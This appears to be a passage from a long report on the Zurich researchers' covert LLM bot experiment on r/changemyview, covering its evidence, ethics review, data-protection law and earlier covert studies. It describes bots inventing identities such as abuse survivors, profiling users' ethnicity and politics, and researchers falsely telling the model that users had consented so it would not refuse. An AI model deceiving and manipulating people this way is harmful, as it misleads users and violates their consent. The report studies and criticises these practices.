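A harder problem is that the delta rates cannot show how many people changed their minds because of the bots. The researchers assigned every post in the experiment to one of the three AI conditions, so they had no comparable group of posts without a bot. OPs on this forum often change their views without one. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) analysed about 40,000 of the forum's posts on social and political subjects from an earlier seven-year period, and OPs had awarded a delta in 47% of them.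 An OP in the experiment might therefore have given a bot a delta for a point that a human would have made an hour later, which would raise the bot's score even though the OP would have reached the same opinion without it.

### What a delta records

Nobody checks later whether a user who gave a delta still holds the new view. Petruzzellis and colleagues looked for lasting effects by following about 29,000 users for up to a year after a post and recording which of 51 social and political communities on Reddit they joined or left. Users who had given a delta were no more likely overall to join or leave a community than users who had not, though seven communities, mostly satirical ones, were exceptions.

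This means that a delta is a poor guide to later behaviour, but it is not good evidence that deltas are meaningless. Someone who comes to think that all teachers deserve more pay, and not just physics teachers, has no reason to leave a political forum. The Zurich researchers reported no follow-up of their own. They pointed out that their accounts had earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, or about 6.5 points per archived comment. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that comments by r/changemyview users in earlier years averaged between seven and nine points, so readers do not seem to have liked the bots' comments unusually well.

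Some critics doubted that the OPs were all human. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, point to the amount of AI-generated content on Reddit and suggest that the LLMs may have been persuading other LLMs. Nobody has published an estimate of how many OPs were automated. But automated OPs would also have read the human replies, so they could explain the gap only if they preferred AI-written comments to human ones. That is possible, but nobody has tested it on these threads.

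For anyone worried about manipulation, the main weakness of the delta rates is that they don't separate honest argument from false testimony, because every condition allowed invented identities. An OP who gave a delta to a supposed domestic violence worker may have found the reasoning sound or deferred to invented experience. The personas may not have helped, however. *Storytelling in Argumentative Discussions* (Nabhani, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2025) notes that psychologists have long thought that stories can shape beliefs, but that it is unclear whether this holds in online argument.

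Whether the bots persuaded people mainly through argument or through false testimony would matter to a platform deciding what to do about AI persuasion. An effective ban on false identities would make the bots much less persuasive if they relied mainly on false testimony, but would have little effect if they relied mainly on argument.

### The dispute over publication

The results are fairly good evidence that replies from an automated system using 2024 models could earn deltas more often than the average human reply. They are weak evidence about how much more persuasive LLMs are than careful human writers, and almost no evidence about lasting changes of belief or the value of profiling. The moderators had an even lower opinion of the research, writing that it "demonstrates nothing new". But their main argument against publication did not depend on the quality of the research. They argued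 that publication would encourage other researchers to intrude on communities in the same way, and that losing the publication was a reasonable penalty. They added that even a properly designed study would have been unethical if conducted this way.

The argument from incentives is strongest when a covert study produces good results. A weak study may struggle to find a journal anyway, but a striking one can greatly advance a researcher's career. If journals refused to publish only the weak studies, researchers would still have a strong reason to run covert experiments in the hope of a striking result.

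The university at first disagreed and called suppression disproportionate, because it considered the risks ("e.g. trauma etc.") minimal and the insights important. Weighing risks against insights is a reasonable way to decide whether a penalty fits an offence, but it does not address the moderators' worry about what other researchers would do next. If ten teams each ran a minimal-risk experiment on the same forum, its users could no longer trust that they were talking to people.

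The university's reply also depends on how important the insights were. The most striking claim in the abstract is the comparison between AI and humans, which was not based on random assignment. The randomised comparison, among three kinds of AI comment, produced one null result and one difference that is hard to interpret.

However, because the study was withheld, nobody outside the team can test the "three to six times" claim, which journalists have repeated widely. Peer reviewers would probably have asked how many posts each condition lost to deletion, what the timing check showed and whether the filter applied to the human baseline. An independent group could in principle check the data and publish corrected figures without crediting the original researchers. But the researchers promised the forum's users that they had permanently stopped using the data, and the users never agreed to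 a second team having it.

Withholding the study did not keep its findings secret. A copy of the abstract is still online, and The Decoder wrote that if the researchers wanted to make the public aware of how manipulative LLMs can be, they had probably succeeded. The researchers lost a publication under their own names. That may discourage an academic who needs papers, but it would do little to stop someone who mainly wants attention for a cause.

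### Older arguments about tainted data

The dispute has a long history in medicine. In 1966 the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 studies he considered unethical or questionable in an article called *Ethics and Clinical Research*. In some, doctors withheld treatment known to work. In another, they injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. Beecher argued that journals should not publish improperly obtained data. He accepted that this would be a loss to medicine, but thought the moral damage from publishing would be greater. He compared the rule to the way American courts exclude illegally obtained evidence, however useful it is.

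The comparison suits the moderators' case. Courts exclude such evidence partly because police officers want convictions, and have less reason to search a house illegally if the search cannot produce one. Researchers similarly want publications. But Beecher's rule has a weakness. If nobody can use data that would help patients, the subjects have borne the risk for nothing, and another team may expose new people to risk to find out the same thing.

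The hardest case of this problem is the freezing experiments at the Dachau concentration camp. In 1942 and 1943, Nazi doctors immersed prisoners in ice water to study freezing and rewarming, and many died. Decades later, some hypothermia researchers wanted to use the measurements because they might help save lives and no one could ethically collect them again. Opponents replied that citing the experiments would treat torture as science and dishonour the people it killed. In 1990 Robert Berger, a surgeon, reviewed the surviving evidence in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He found the experiments badly conducted and reported, with signs of falsification, and considered their results useless, so in his view there was no scientific value to weigh against the wrong.

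The Zurich study is far less grave than these cases. The users of r/changemyview argued with strangers they thought were human, but nobody tortured them or withheld medical treatment from them. The objection that using the data dishonours the dead does not apply here, and it would be wrong to argue as if it did.

In one respect, however, the case for withholding publication is stronger for the Zurich experiment than for the Dachau experiments, even though the Zurich experiment was the milder wrong. Refusing to cite the Dachau measurements deters almost nobody, because the regime that produced them is gone and no ordinary research career leads to such an experiment. Covert experiments with LLMs cost little, and many researchers have the skills to run one. A journal article about the Zurich experiment would have shown them that such work can be published.

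The argument from necessity is also weaker for the Zurich data. The hypothermia researchers could say that no ethical experiment would ever supply the missing measurements. Persuasion researchers can recruit volunteers and randomise them, so they do not need the Zurich data to learn whether LLMs persuade people. They might still want it to learn how persuasion works on people who do not know they are being studied, but the flaws in the human comparison make it much less useful for that purpose too.

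### Reusing the released comments

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text of the released comments and did not use the researchers' results. In their ethics statement, they argued that this was secondary analysis of public material, that it neither repeated nor extended the experiment, and that ignoring such episodes does nothing to reduce the risk. They also considered the work exempt from ethics review because the posts were not written by humans and contained no identifying information.

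This work creates different incentives from publishing the original study. It gives the Zurich team no credit, citing the team's abstract as "Anonymous", and the prospect of strangers cataloguing an experiment's false claims would do little to encourage a researcher planning a covert one. The release also came from the moderators, who had opposed publication of the results, so they evidently saw a difference between the two. Users can also learn something from the analysis about what happened to them, such as how often the bots invented a life story.

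The claim that the archive contains nothing from human subjects is too strong, because the bots sometimes repeated what the people they were answering had written. One example printed in Jaidka and Ahmed's paper opens with a blunt remark about other people's stupidity and then criticises that attitude, so the opening line is almost certainly a quotation from the original poster. A reader could search for such a line and find the account that posted it. Some comments also came from the personalised condition, so they may reflect guesses about an original poster's ethnicity or politics.

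Reddit users have objected to much less intrusive research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a British team that collected posts from a schizophrenia forum, anonymised them and published an analysis in June 2024. The team did not contact or deceive anyone, but forum members objected that nobody had asked for their consent and that readers might be able to identify them. The paper was later retracted.

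The r/changemyview archive has better standing than that, because the moderators chose to release it. But they could speak only for the forum, and the OPs had no say in whether their words were included. Anyone who reuses the comments could reduce this problem by removing quoted passages and links to the original threads before sharing the data. Doing so would barely affect a study of how often the bots claimed false identities. It would be harder to protect the OPs this way in a study of which comments won deltas, because researchers would need to read what the OPs said in the threads.

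## How did the study pass ethics review, and would stricter rules have stopped it?

When the researchers disclosed the experiment to r/changemyview's moderators, they said the University of Zurich's review board had approved it and gave an approval number, 24.04.01. The university later said its ethics committee had only reviewed the plan and offered advice, which the researchers were legally free to ignore.

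### The committee's review

The researchers applied to the Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, their application covered four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in "value-based political discourse", and only one of them involved AI bots. A study with that aim might test whether a conservative who opposes a carbon tax becomes less hostile to it when a chatbot presents it as a duty to look after inherited land. The application does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare it in detail with what the researchers did.

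The committee considered the forum study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee advised the researchers on informing participants and following the platform's rules, and told them to justify their approach better.

The researchers could not have followed the committee's advice about platform rules and still run this experiment. r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI text, so they would have had to label the bots or go elsewhere. The committee's advice, taken literally, was therefore against a covert AI study on this forum. The committee may not have realised this, because the university's description of the application mentions only "online forums and subreddits" without naming one.

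The advice to inform participants as much as possible was more open to interpretation. The researchers said the committee had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical", The Washington Post reported, which is compatible with that advice. But the researchers could have written to the original posters after they finished collecting data, and they did not.

The experiment also changed after the review. According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised "values based arguments", and the researchers switched during the experiment to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it again. This change was substantial because a bot can appeal to someone's values using only their post, but personalising arguments the way the researchers chose required guessing the person's ethnicity and politics. If the moderators are right, the committee never considered whether the researchers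 should make those guesses.

The researchers may not have thought they needed a new review. They had pointed the moderators to the provision for group applications. A committee that accepts a group application approves an outline, and it may be unclear which later decisions fill in details and which change the study.

It is also unclear who was responsible for the experiment when it began. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, and that no Zurich researchers or students worked on it while it ran. The university concluded that the researchers were responsible for the project, yet they were still citing its approval in March 2025. It also gave a formal warning to the principal investigator, who, if this was the lead researcher, no longer worked there.

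The university promised stricter review after the complaint. It also said it would make "firmer recommendations", according to Synopsis, a French-language digest of the Swiss press, but these would still not be binding.

### Why Swiss research law probably did not apply

Some Swiss ethics committees can stop a study. Under the Human Research Act, in force since 2014, researchers need authorisation from a cantonal ethics committee before they start, and going ahead without it can be a crime. But the Act covers only research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. It treats mental illness as a disease, so researchers would probably need authorisation to test whether a chatbot relieves depression, but they would not need it to test whether a chatbot can change someone's mind about teachers' pay.

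This limit reflects the Swiss constitution, which requires informed consent for biological and medical research but not for social science. The Act's scope depends on what researchers are studying, and the Zurich researchers were studying persuasion. A false story about rape could distress a reader who had been raped, but that risk did not bring the experiment under the Act. The experiment would have come closer to falling under the Act if the researchers had measured the bots' effect on readers' mental health.

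Swiss universities can set their own rules for research outside the Act. At the University of Lucerne, such research must go to an internal board before it begins if it affects the human body or puts stress on the psyche, according to the university's *Ethics Board*. Researchers may submit other projects voluntarily. A rule like this would have made little difference in Zurich, where the researchers did apply for review.

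The Human Research Act lets researchers give participants incomplete information if the method requires it and the risks are minimal. They must then explain the study as soon as possible and ask for permission to use the data. The Zurich researchers would have struggled to meet these terms, because the original posters had not agreed to take part in any study, and nobody asked them afterwards for permission to use their data.

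### The American test for research without consent

The US Common Rule sets out more fully when researchers may do without consent altogether. It did not bind the Zurich team, but it provides a useful test of whether a committee with real authority could have approved the experiment. Under section 46.116(f), an ethics committee may grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to run a study without informed consent, only if it finds that:

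1. the research involves no more than minimal risk
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver
3. if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the research with the identities removed
4. the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare
5. where appropriate, the researchers will give subjects additional relevant information afterwards.

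The university called the risks minimal, and the researchers felt that the bots had done "little harm". But Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, wrote that manipulating people in online communities through deception "is not 'low risk'", as Retraction Watch reported. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), said that the bot posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life.

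Hurst's reason is debatable, since people on Reddit often describe traumatic events, and some of them are probably lying. Reading such a story may be no riskier for a regular user than normal use of the site. But the bots could also use a story to argue against what a real survivor had just written, as when a bot posing as a survivor of statutory rape replied to a post about sexual violence against men. An ethics committee would need evidence of how users reacted to settle the question. It could reasonably approve bots that argue about film reviews and reject bots that claim to have been raped.

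Whether the experiment meets the practicability condition depends on how broadly one defines the research. A study of volunteers could have shown whether LLMs can persuade people, but not how LLMs persuade people who do not know about the experiment. If researchers may define their question that narrowly, they can make almost any covert experiment appear to need a waiver of consent. An ethics committee therefore has to ask whether the narrow question is worth answering.

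In 2008 a US federal advisory committee on research protections recommended reading "practicably" strictly, so that researchers must show they could not do the research without a waiver of consent. The cost or trouble of getting consent is not enough, and it seems that people's probable refusal is not enough either. The Zurich team said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. This was true of the original posters, because a warning would have told them what the bots were, but it does not explain why the researchers did not ask the moderators privately. The moderators would have said no, but their refusal would not have been a practical obstacle to asking.

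A waiver would also have covered only what the research needed, and the comparison among the three conditions did not need invented identities.

The condition on identifiable information may not have applied, because the Common Rule distinguishes private information from what people post publicly. If it did apply, two of the three kinds of bot raise little difficulty. They could answer a post without using its author's history, and the researchers could have removed usernames before analysing the results. The personalised bots had to link each profile to a particular account to send the tailored reply to the right person. This meets the condition, but only if testing personalisation was worth doing.

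**Rights and welfare.** Every waiver of consent removes the right to refuse, so if that were the only right at issue, no study could qualify for one. An ethics committee would therefore look for other rights the experiment affected. The strongest candidate is the OPs' right to control the use of information about their ethnicity and politics. European law protects such information even when someone infers it from public posts.

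The experiment did worst on the condition that participants be informed afterwards, although this would have been the easiest to meet. The researchers told the moderators but left it to them to tell the users. The words "where appropriate" give an ethics committee some discretion, for instance when learning about a deception would hurt someone more than the deception did. That might excuse the researchers from messaging a few especially vulnerable people, but it would hardly justify messaging no one.

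Hurst's similar list in Horizons is stricter about what happens after the experiment. She says researchers must inform participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask for consent and let them keep their data out of the study. She also requires that the knowledge be valuable enough to justify waiving consent.

The experiment as the researchers ran it would probably have failed the American test. An ethics committee might have approved a smaller version in which the bots gave sound arguments on low-stakes topics, did not claim human experiences and did not profile anyone, and the researchers messaged every original poster afterward. That version would still have broken the forum's rules.

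The researchers could not have avoided the test by claiming the exemption for benign behavioural interventions. These are brief, harmless and painless activities that are unlikely to have a significant lasting effect, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find them offensive or embarrassing. Solving puzzles under different kinds of background noise is a standard example. The exemption requires adults to agree beforehand to take part and, if the study misleads them, to be misled. The OPs agreed to neither. Some of the comments would also have failed the requirement about offence.

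### What professional codes require

The American Psychological Association's code is stricter about consent than its rules on deception alone might suggest. Psychologists may skip consent if a study is unlikely to cause distress or harm and falls into a listed category, such as research using anonymous questionnaires, archives or observation of people in their natural surroundings. The Reddit study went beyond observation because the researchers posted arguments to change people's views. The code also allows research without consent where the law or an institution's regulations permit it. A Zurich psychologist relying on that clause would have pointed to the university's ethics committee, which says researchers are responsible for their own projects.

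The American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* (2020) says researchers may not hand over their ethical judgment to a review board. It also says they should generally seek consent from people they engage directly, especially when a study carries more than minimal risk or when people would plausibly refuse. They should avoid compromising political processes without the consent of those directly involved, and openly explain any departure from the principles.

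The political scientists take the unusual view that expecting people to refuse is a reason to ask for their consent, even though it also gives researchers a reason to avoid asking. This fits the Zurich case closely, since the moderators have said they would have refused. That does not prove that each original poster would have refused too, but people who had chosen a forum that bans undisclosed bots seem unlikely to have welcomed one.

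The Association of Internet Researchers' 2019 guidelines, *Ethical Guidelines 3.0*, set few fixed rules and instead give researchers questions to work through at each stage of a project. Retraction Watch notes that the guidelines discuss how hard it can be to get informed consent online, and urge researchers to reduce harm through their choice of questions and their handling of sensitive data. Guiding questions suit a field where projects range from counting hashtags to interviewing refugees, but a team convinced of its own importance can answer them in its own favour.

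None of these codes is law, and the Zurich researchers' field is not publicly known. Even if one of the codes covered them, a professional association can usually only discipline its own members.

The codes deal mostly with individuals. Hurst argues in Horizons that the researchers also needed community consent, which means that a group, or those who speak for it, agrees to research that affects it. She says the rule was originally meant for rural communities but also applies to places such as schools, where a researcher asks the administration before starting. She thinks the researchers should have treated Reddit moderators the same way, because they look after a space and enforce its rules.

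One objection is that moderators are volunteers whom the users did not necessarily choose. The moderators of r/schizophrenia addressed this by polling users about future research requests after the dispute over a British team's analysis of the forum's posts. The forum's rules already required moderators to approve all research, but the team had not asked. The users kept the rule, Retraction Watch reports. The moderators also created a tag that let people opt out of data collection, but removed it when nobody used it. A poll gives moderators a better claim to speak for their forum, but it does not entitle them to consent on a user's behalf to a researcher guessing that user's ethnicity.

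Ethics review is rare in research on Reddit. Retraction Watch cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of the papers examined mentioned a term such as "institutional review board". Many such papers only analyse existing posts, which often needs no review, so the rest did not necessarily break a rule. But the figure does suggest that many researchers are used to treating Reddit as a source of text, and may not consider what changes when they start writing to its users.

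### Guessing ethnicity and politics

Data protection law applied to the experiment, whether or not research law did, because the researchers processed information about identifiable people. A username can be enough to identify someone, especially if that person has written many posts about their town, job and family.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveals ethnic origin or political opinions unless an exception applies. The regulation can apply to a Swiss team that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, and some of the OPs probably lived there. The prohibition also covers inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the prohibition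 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. The researchers therefore could not avoid the prohibition by arguing that the LLM's guesses might be wrong.

They might have relied on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public". An OP who writes "as a lifelong socialist" has made his politics public in this sense. But the researchers instructed the LLM to look for much less direct clues, according to the instructions published by 404 Media, such as "use of non-English phrases" for ethnicity and the forums a user visited for political orientation. It is a stretch to say that someone who posts a sentence in Spanish has manifestly made his ethnicity public.

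The GDPR also has an exception for scientific research, but it must rest on EU law or a member state's law that includes safeguards for the people concerned. It is not obvious which law a Swiss team could have used. Another provision lets researchers who collect data from sources other than the people themselves delay telling them about it, if telling them would seriously damage the research. That would help justify silence while the bots were posting, but not after the researchers had finished collecting data.

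Swiss law also treats ethnic origin and political views as sensitive, but which law applied depends on who ran the experiment. Zurich's cantonal act governs the university, and the Federal Act on Data Protection governs private individuals. Dominika Blonski, the canton's data protection commissioner, told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university, its faculty or individual researchers had conducted the research. She was concerned about signs that users had been profiled, but she had not yet opened a formal investigation.

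If the federal act applied, the researchers had two plausible defences. People generally cannot complain about the processing of data they made public themselves unless they forbade its use, although this raises the same difficulty about inferences as the European rule. The act also allows research for purposes that do not relate to specific people, if researchers anonymise the data as soon as they can and publish nothing that identifies anyone.

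This research exception fits most surveys well. A sociologist who studies how age affects voting needs to know each respondent's age, but has no interest in any particular respondent. The personalised bots are a harder case because the researchers used each profile to influence the person it described, even though they published only averages. A court might decide that the averages were the purpose and the messages merely a step towards them. It might equally decide that the processing relates to a specific person when someone receives an argument tailored to his supposed ethnicity.

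Swiss law may also give people a right to know that they are talking to an AI. Eurospider, a Swiss software company, reports that the federal data protection authority confirmed in May 2025 that the federal data protection act applies directly to AI. The company takes this to mean that users must be able to tell whether they are dealing with an AI, and that high-risk profiling requires an impact assessment beforehand. A company's summary is weak evidence of what a court would decide, and the duty to inform people has exceptions.

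Explicit consent would have resolved most of these difficulties. The researchers falsely told the LLM that they had consent, probably to stop it from refusing the task. If so, they had foreseen that profiling people without consent might be a problem, at least to the extent that the model might refuse to do it.

### What breaking the platform's rules means in law

Anyone who opens a Reddit account accepts the company's user agreement and must also follow the rules of individual forums. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules, and Ben Lee of Reddit said the experiment also broke the user agreement. Breaking the agreement would normally be a breach of contract. Reddit could close the accounts, as it did, or sue, but it would usually have to prove a loss to win substantial damages. Individual OPs would find it harder to sue for breach of contract, because the contract is between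 Reddit and the account holder.

Breaking a website's terms is not automatically a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, American researchers wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex, but they feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law because the sites prohibited false information. In 2020 a federal court in Washington held that violating those terms would not by itself break the law. The Supreme Court read the same law narrowly a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to search.

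Breaking a website's terms can still create legal liability. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not hacking, but in 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through fake accounts. The Zurich researchers had also used false accounts on a public site, and the clearest legal claim against them was for breach of contract. No court appears to have ruled on that claim.

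The *Sandvig* case also shows why an ethics committee should not treat every breach of platform rules as misconduct. A job site that discriminates has reason to ban people who test it for discrimination, and if researchers always obeyed such rules, companies could choose who investigated them. By contrast, volunteers enforced r/changemyview's ban on undisclosed AI comments on behalf of users who wanted to argue with other people, and those users became the subjects of the experiment. Dominique Sprumont, who heads the research ethics commission of the canton of Vaud, told Swissinfo that the issue went beyond deception, because the researchers had wilfully broken rules on which a community had built its trust.

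### What might have stopped the experiment

A committee with the powers of an American institutional review board could have made the Zurich committee's advice binding, and could have halted the study for departing from the approved plan. Under the Common Rule, researchers must get approval before changing an approved study, except to remove an immediate danger to subjects, so the switch to personalised arguments would have needed new approval. A lead researcher who left the university would normally have had to transfer the study or close it.

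These powers would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because boards must use judgment to decide whether a study meets the conditions for a waiver. A board that found the risks minimal, as the University of Zurich did, might have approved much of the experiment. A binding decision also works only if researchers report what they are doing, because the committee reviews the plan in advance and does not see what the bots later post.

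The Zurich committee had no binding authority, but it had some indirect power because many scientific journals require ethics review. The University of Lucerne gives this requirement as one reason for offering review to researchers whose projects do not need it. If the Zurich committee had rejected the forum study outright, the researchers might have had trouble publishing it, and publication was presumably one of their reasons for doing it. The committee lost most of that power when it gave an opinion that the researchers could present as approval.

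Examining the software more closely might have been as effective as a stricter rule. Hurst, who said she would have required the moderators' authorisation and a debriefing, admitted in Horizons that she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Fifty sample replies to old posts from the forum probably would have alerted her, because the bots often invented personal histories, whereas a written description of "LLM-driven conversational agents" would not have. A reviewer who also asked for the profiling instructions, once the researchers had written them, would have seen the claim that users had given informed consent and could have asked for the consent forms.

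## What followed from earlier covert experiments on unsuspecting people?

Researchers and companies experimented on people without asking them long before the Zurich team did. One experiment ended in a payment to a state regulator, and another got a university banned from contributing to the Linux operating system. Others drew little public protest, even though they used false accounts to try to change how strangers behaved.

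### Facebook's News Feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its ranked list of friends' posts, to see whether emotions spread between people who never meet face to face. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported the results for 689,003 users.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side. Software hid some posts containing a positive word in one experiment and some containing a negative word in the other. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden on any given viewing. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages. The researchers then counted the positive and negative words in what the users wrote themselves.

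The effects were very small. When the software hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points. The average update had about 40 words, so this is roughly one fewer positive word in every 25 updates. The difference was about 0.02 standard deviations, and none of the other effects on emotional words was larger. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words.

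These figures measure what people wrote, which may not reflect how they felt. Someone who sees fewer cheerful posts may just feel less pressure to sound cheerful. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a few people, such as users who were already depressed.

No ethics committee approved the experiment in advance. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two authors were at Cornell University, whose review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, so Cornell's position rested on Facebook having carried it out.

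The authors wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Forbes later reported that Facebook did not add research to the policy's list of uses until May 2012, four months after the experiment. Even if the policy had mentioned research earlier, users would not have learned of this study from it, and they could not have refused to take part without leaving Facebook.

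The publication of the Facebook study in June 2014 caused an international outcry. In July the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without retracting it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, editor-in-chief Verma wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule. He defended the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

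The journal did not retract the paper. Kramer wrote that, in hindsight, its benefits might not have justified the anxiety it had caused. In October 2014 Facebook announced a stricter review for research on sensitive subjects, but the review was internal and gave users no say in future experiments.

### The Montana election mailers

Four months after the Facebook paper appeared, three political scientists at Stanford and Dartmouth mailed 102,780 cards to registered voters in Montana, about 15% of the state's electorate. The fullest account is *McCulloch v. Stanford and Dartmouth*, a 2015 decision by the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator.

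Two seats on Montana's Supreme Court were up for election. The races were officially nonpartisan, and the researchers wanted to know whether more people would vote in them if they knew the candidates' politics. Each card placed the four candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative, with Barack Obama and Mitt Romney as reference points. The researchers had worked out the positions from campaign donation records. They planned to compare voting in precincts that received the cards with voting in those that did not.

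The card looked official because it was titled "2014 Montana General Election Voter Information Guide" and displayed the Great Seal of Montana, which the researchers had no permission to use. NPR's *Political Scientists Find A Guinea Pig* pointed out that the fine print described the guide as part of a joint research project at the two universities, so the experiment was not completely covert. But a voter who read that line would not have learned that the researchers were testing the card's effect on voting.

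The researchers did try to avoid swaying the election. They expected liberals to vote at lower rates, so they sent about five cards to liberal-leaning voters for every three to conservative-leaning ones. They also assumed from the lopsided primary results that neither race would be close. Jeremy Johnson, a Montana political scientist whom the regulator hired to examine the study, called their turnout assumptions guesswork. He added that they seemed unaware of how heated one of the races had become; outside conservative groups eventually spent about $1.36 million on it.

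No university review board had approved the Montana study. The Dartmouth researcher had submitted an earlier mailer, for a New Hampshire primary, to his university's board, but that mailer had no state seal and went to fewer voters than the Montana one. The Stanford researchers did not consult their board, and Stanford called this an oversight.

The office of the Montana Commissioner of Political Practices took more than 100 calls and emails about the card, "by far more protests than on any other 2014 election activity", according to its *From the Commissioner…*. Jon Tester, a US senator from Montana, told NPR that elections "should not be a lab for political experiments". On 28 October, a week before election day, the presidents of both universities apologised in a letter to voters and asked them to ignore the card. Posting the letter cost Stanford $51,343. The letters arrived before election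 day, but people could already vote by mail, so some may have returned their ballots after seeing the card but before receiving the apology.

The professors said the mailing was pure research (Montana Public Radio, 2015), but the commissioner decided that it was campaigning. He reasoned that the researchers had chosen recipients by political leaning, and that a conservative who learned which candidate stood closer to Romney would tend to vote for that candidate. That reasoning is disputable, since the card endorsed nobody and a newspaper's voter guide might have the same effect. His point that Montana's campaign law has no exception for academics was stronger. The universities had not registered or reported their spending. Both sitting judges kept their seats in the election. In 2017 the universities settled the complaint for nearly $13,600 (Associated Press, 2017), about a quarter of what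 the apology had cost.

In Good Authority's *Campaign experiment found to be in violation of Montana law* (2015), Johnson argued that the missing ethics review mattered less than it seemed. Dartmouth's board would probably have approved the Montana card anyway, because a postcard does almost no harm to the person who receives it. The serious risk was a changed election result, which would have affected everyone in the state. The board's handling of the New Hampshire mailer supports his argument. The researcher wrote in that application that he did not plan to tell recipients they were in a study, and the board did not object.

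### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and all Android phones. Programmers email proposed changes, called patches, and volunteers or company employees review them before they enter the code. In August 2020 a team at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get a security flaw past these reviewers by disguising it as a small fix. The team called such patches "hypocrite commits".

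The researchers wrote to the reviewers under false identities. Pavel Machek, a kernel developer, quotes a timeline of the messages in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), and one sender's address contains the name "jameslouisebond". The University of Minnesota counted only four patches, one of them valid, and said that none got past review (*Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021). It dated the first patch to 9 August, but the timeline starts on 4 August.

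The researchers said their university's review board had decided that their study was not research on human subjects. The patches tested procedures that consisted of people reading emails and deciding whether to trust them, but the board may have thought of these as software procedures.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper. According to *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper* (Corbet, 2021), the four reviewers' scores put it in the top 5% of submissions. Security researchers complained to the conference's chairs around the start of December 2020, but the paper was still due to appear the following spring.

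In April 2021 the same research group submitted patches from a different project. The university later said the patches were honest but poor work. Because the group had lied to them before, the developers could not easily tell its bad work from sabotage. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, suspected another experiment and banned the university from contributing. Developers then had to recheck 435 of the university's earlier contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*.

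The researchers apologised within days in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), explaining that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. The Zurich team later gave much the same reason for not telling Reddit users about its experiment. Two days after the letter, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper because they had lacked "appropriate consent and approval". The ban led to the withdrawal in less than a week, after almost five months of complaints from other academics had failed to do so.

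The affair changed some rules. The conference announced that it would have an ethics review board from the following year (IEEE S&P, 2021). The kernel's documentation now includes guidelines that require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) still lists the case among the incidents behind the growing interest in ethics at security conferences.

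Some people thought the reaction excessive. In the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN, one reader compared the experiment to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior at the company would have authorised those emails. This is the important difference, because no one with authority over the kernel had agreed to the test. A researcher who had complained to the conference argued in the same discussion that wasting people's time without their consent is itself a harm. It was probably the main harm in this case. A third reader noted that the Linux advisory board had thanked 85 developers for helping to recheck the university's code.

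### Koko and the first dispute over a language model

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of Koko, announced on Twitter that the service had "provided mental health support to about 4,000 people" with the help of GPT-3, an LLM made by OpenAI. On Koko, people describe their troubles and other users write back with encouragement. During the trial, helpers could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then edit it or send it unchanged. Morris wrote that this had produced about 30,000 messages, that recipients rated them more highly than messages written by people alone, and that response times had halved. But he wrote that once people learned a machine had helped write the messages, "it didn't work".

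Many readers took this to mean that Koko had let distressed people believe they were hearing from a human and told them the truth afterwards. Critics said the trial should have had ethics review and informed consent. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him. He said that the feature was opt-in, that users knew about it, and that nobody had been chatting with GPT-3 directly. According to reports at the time, the messages carried a note that Koko's bot had helped write them.

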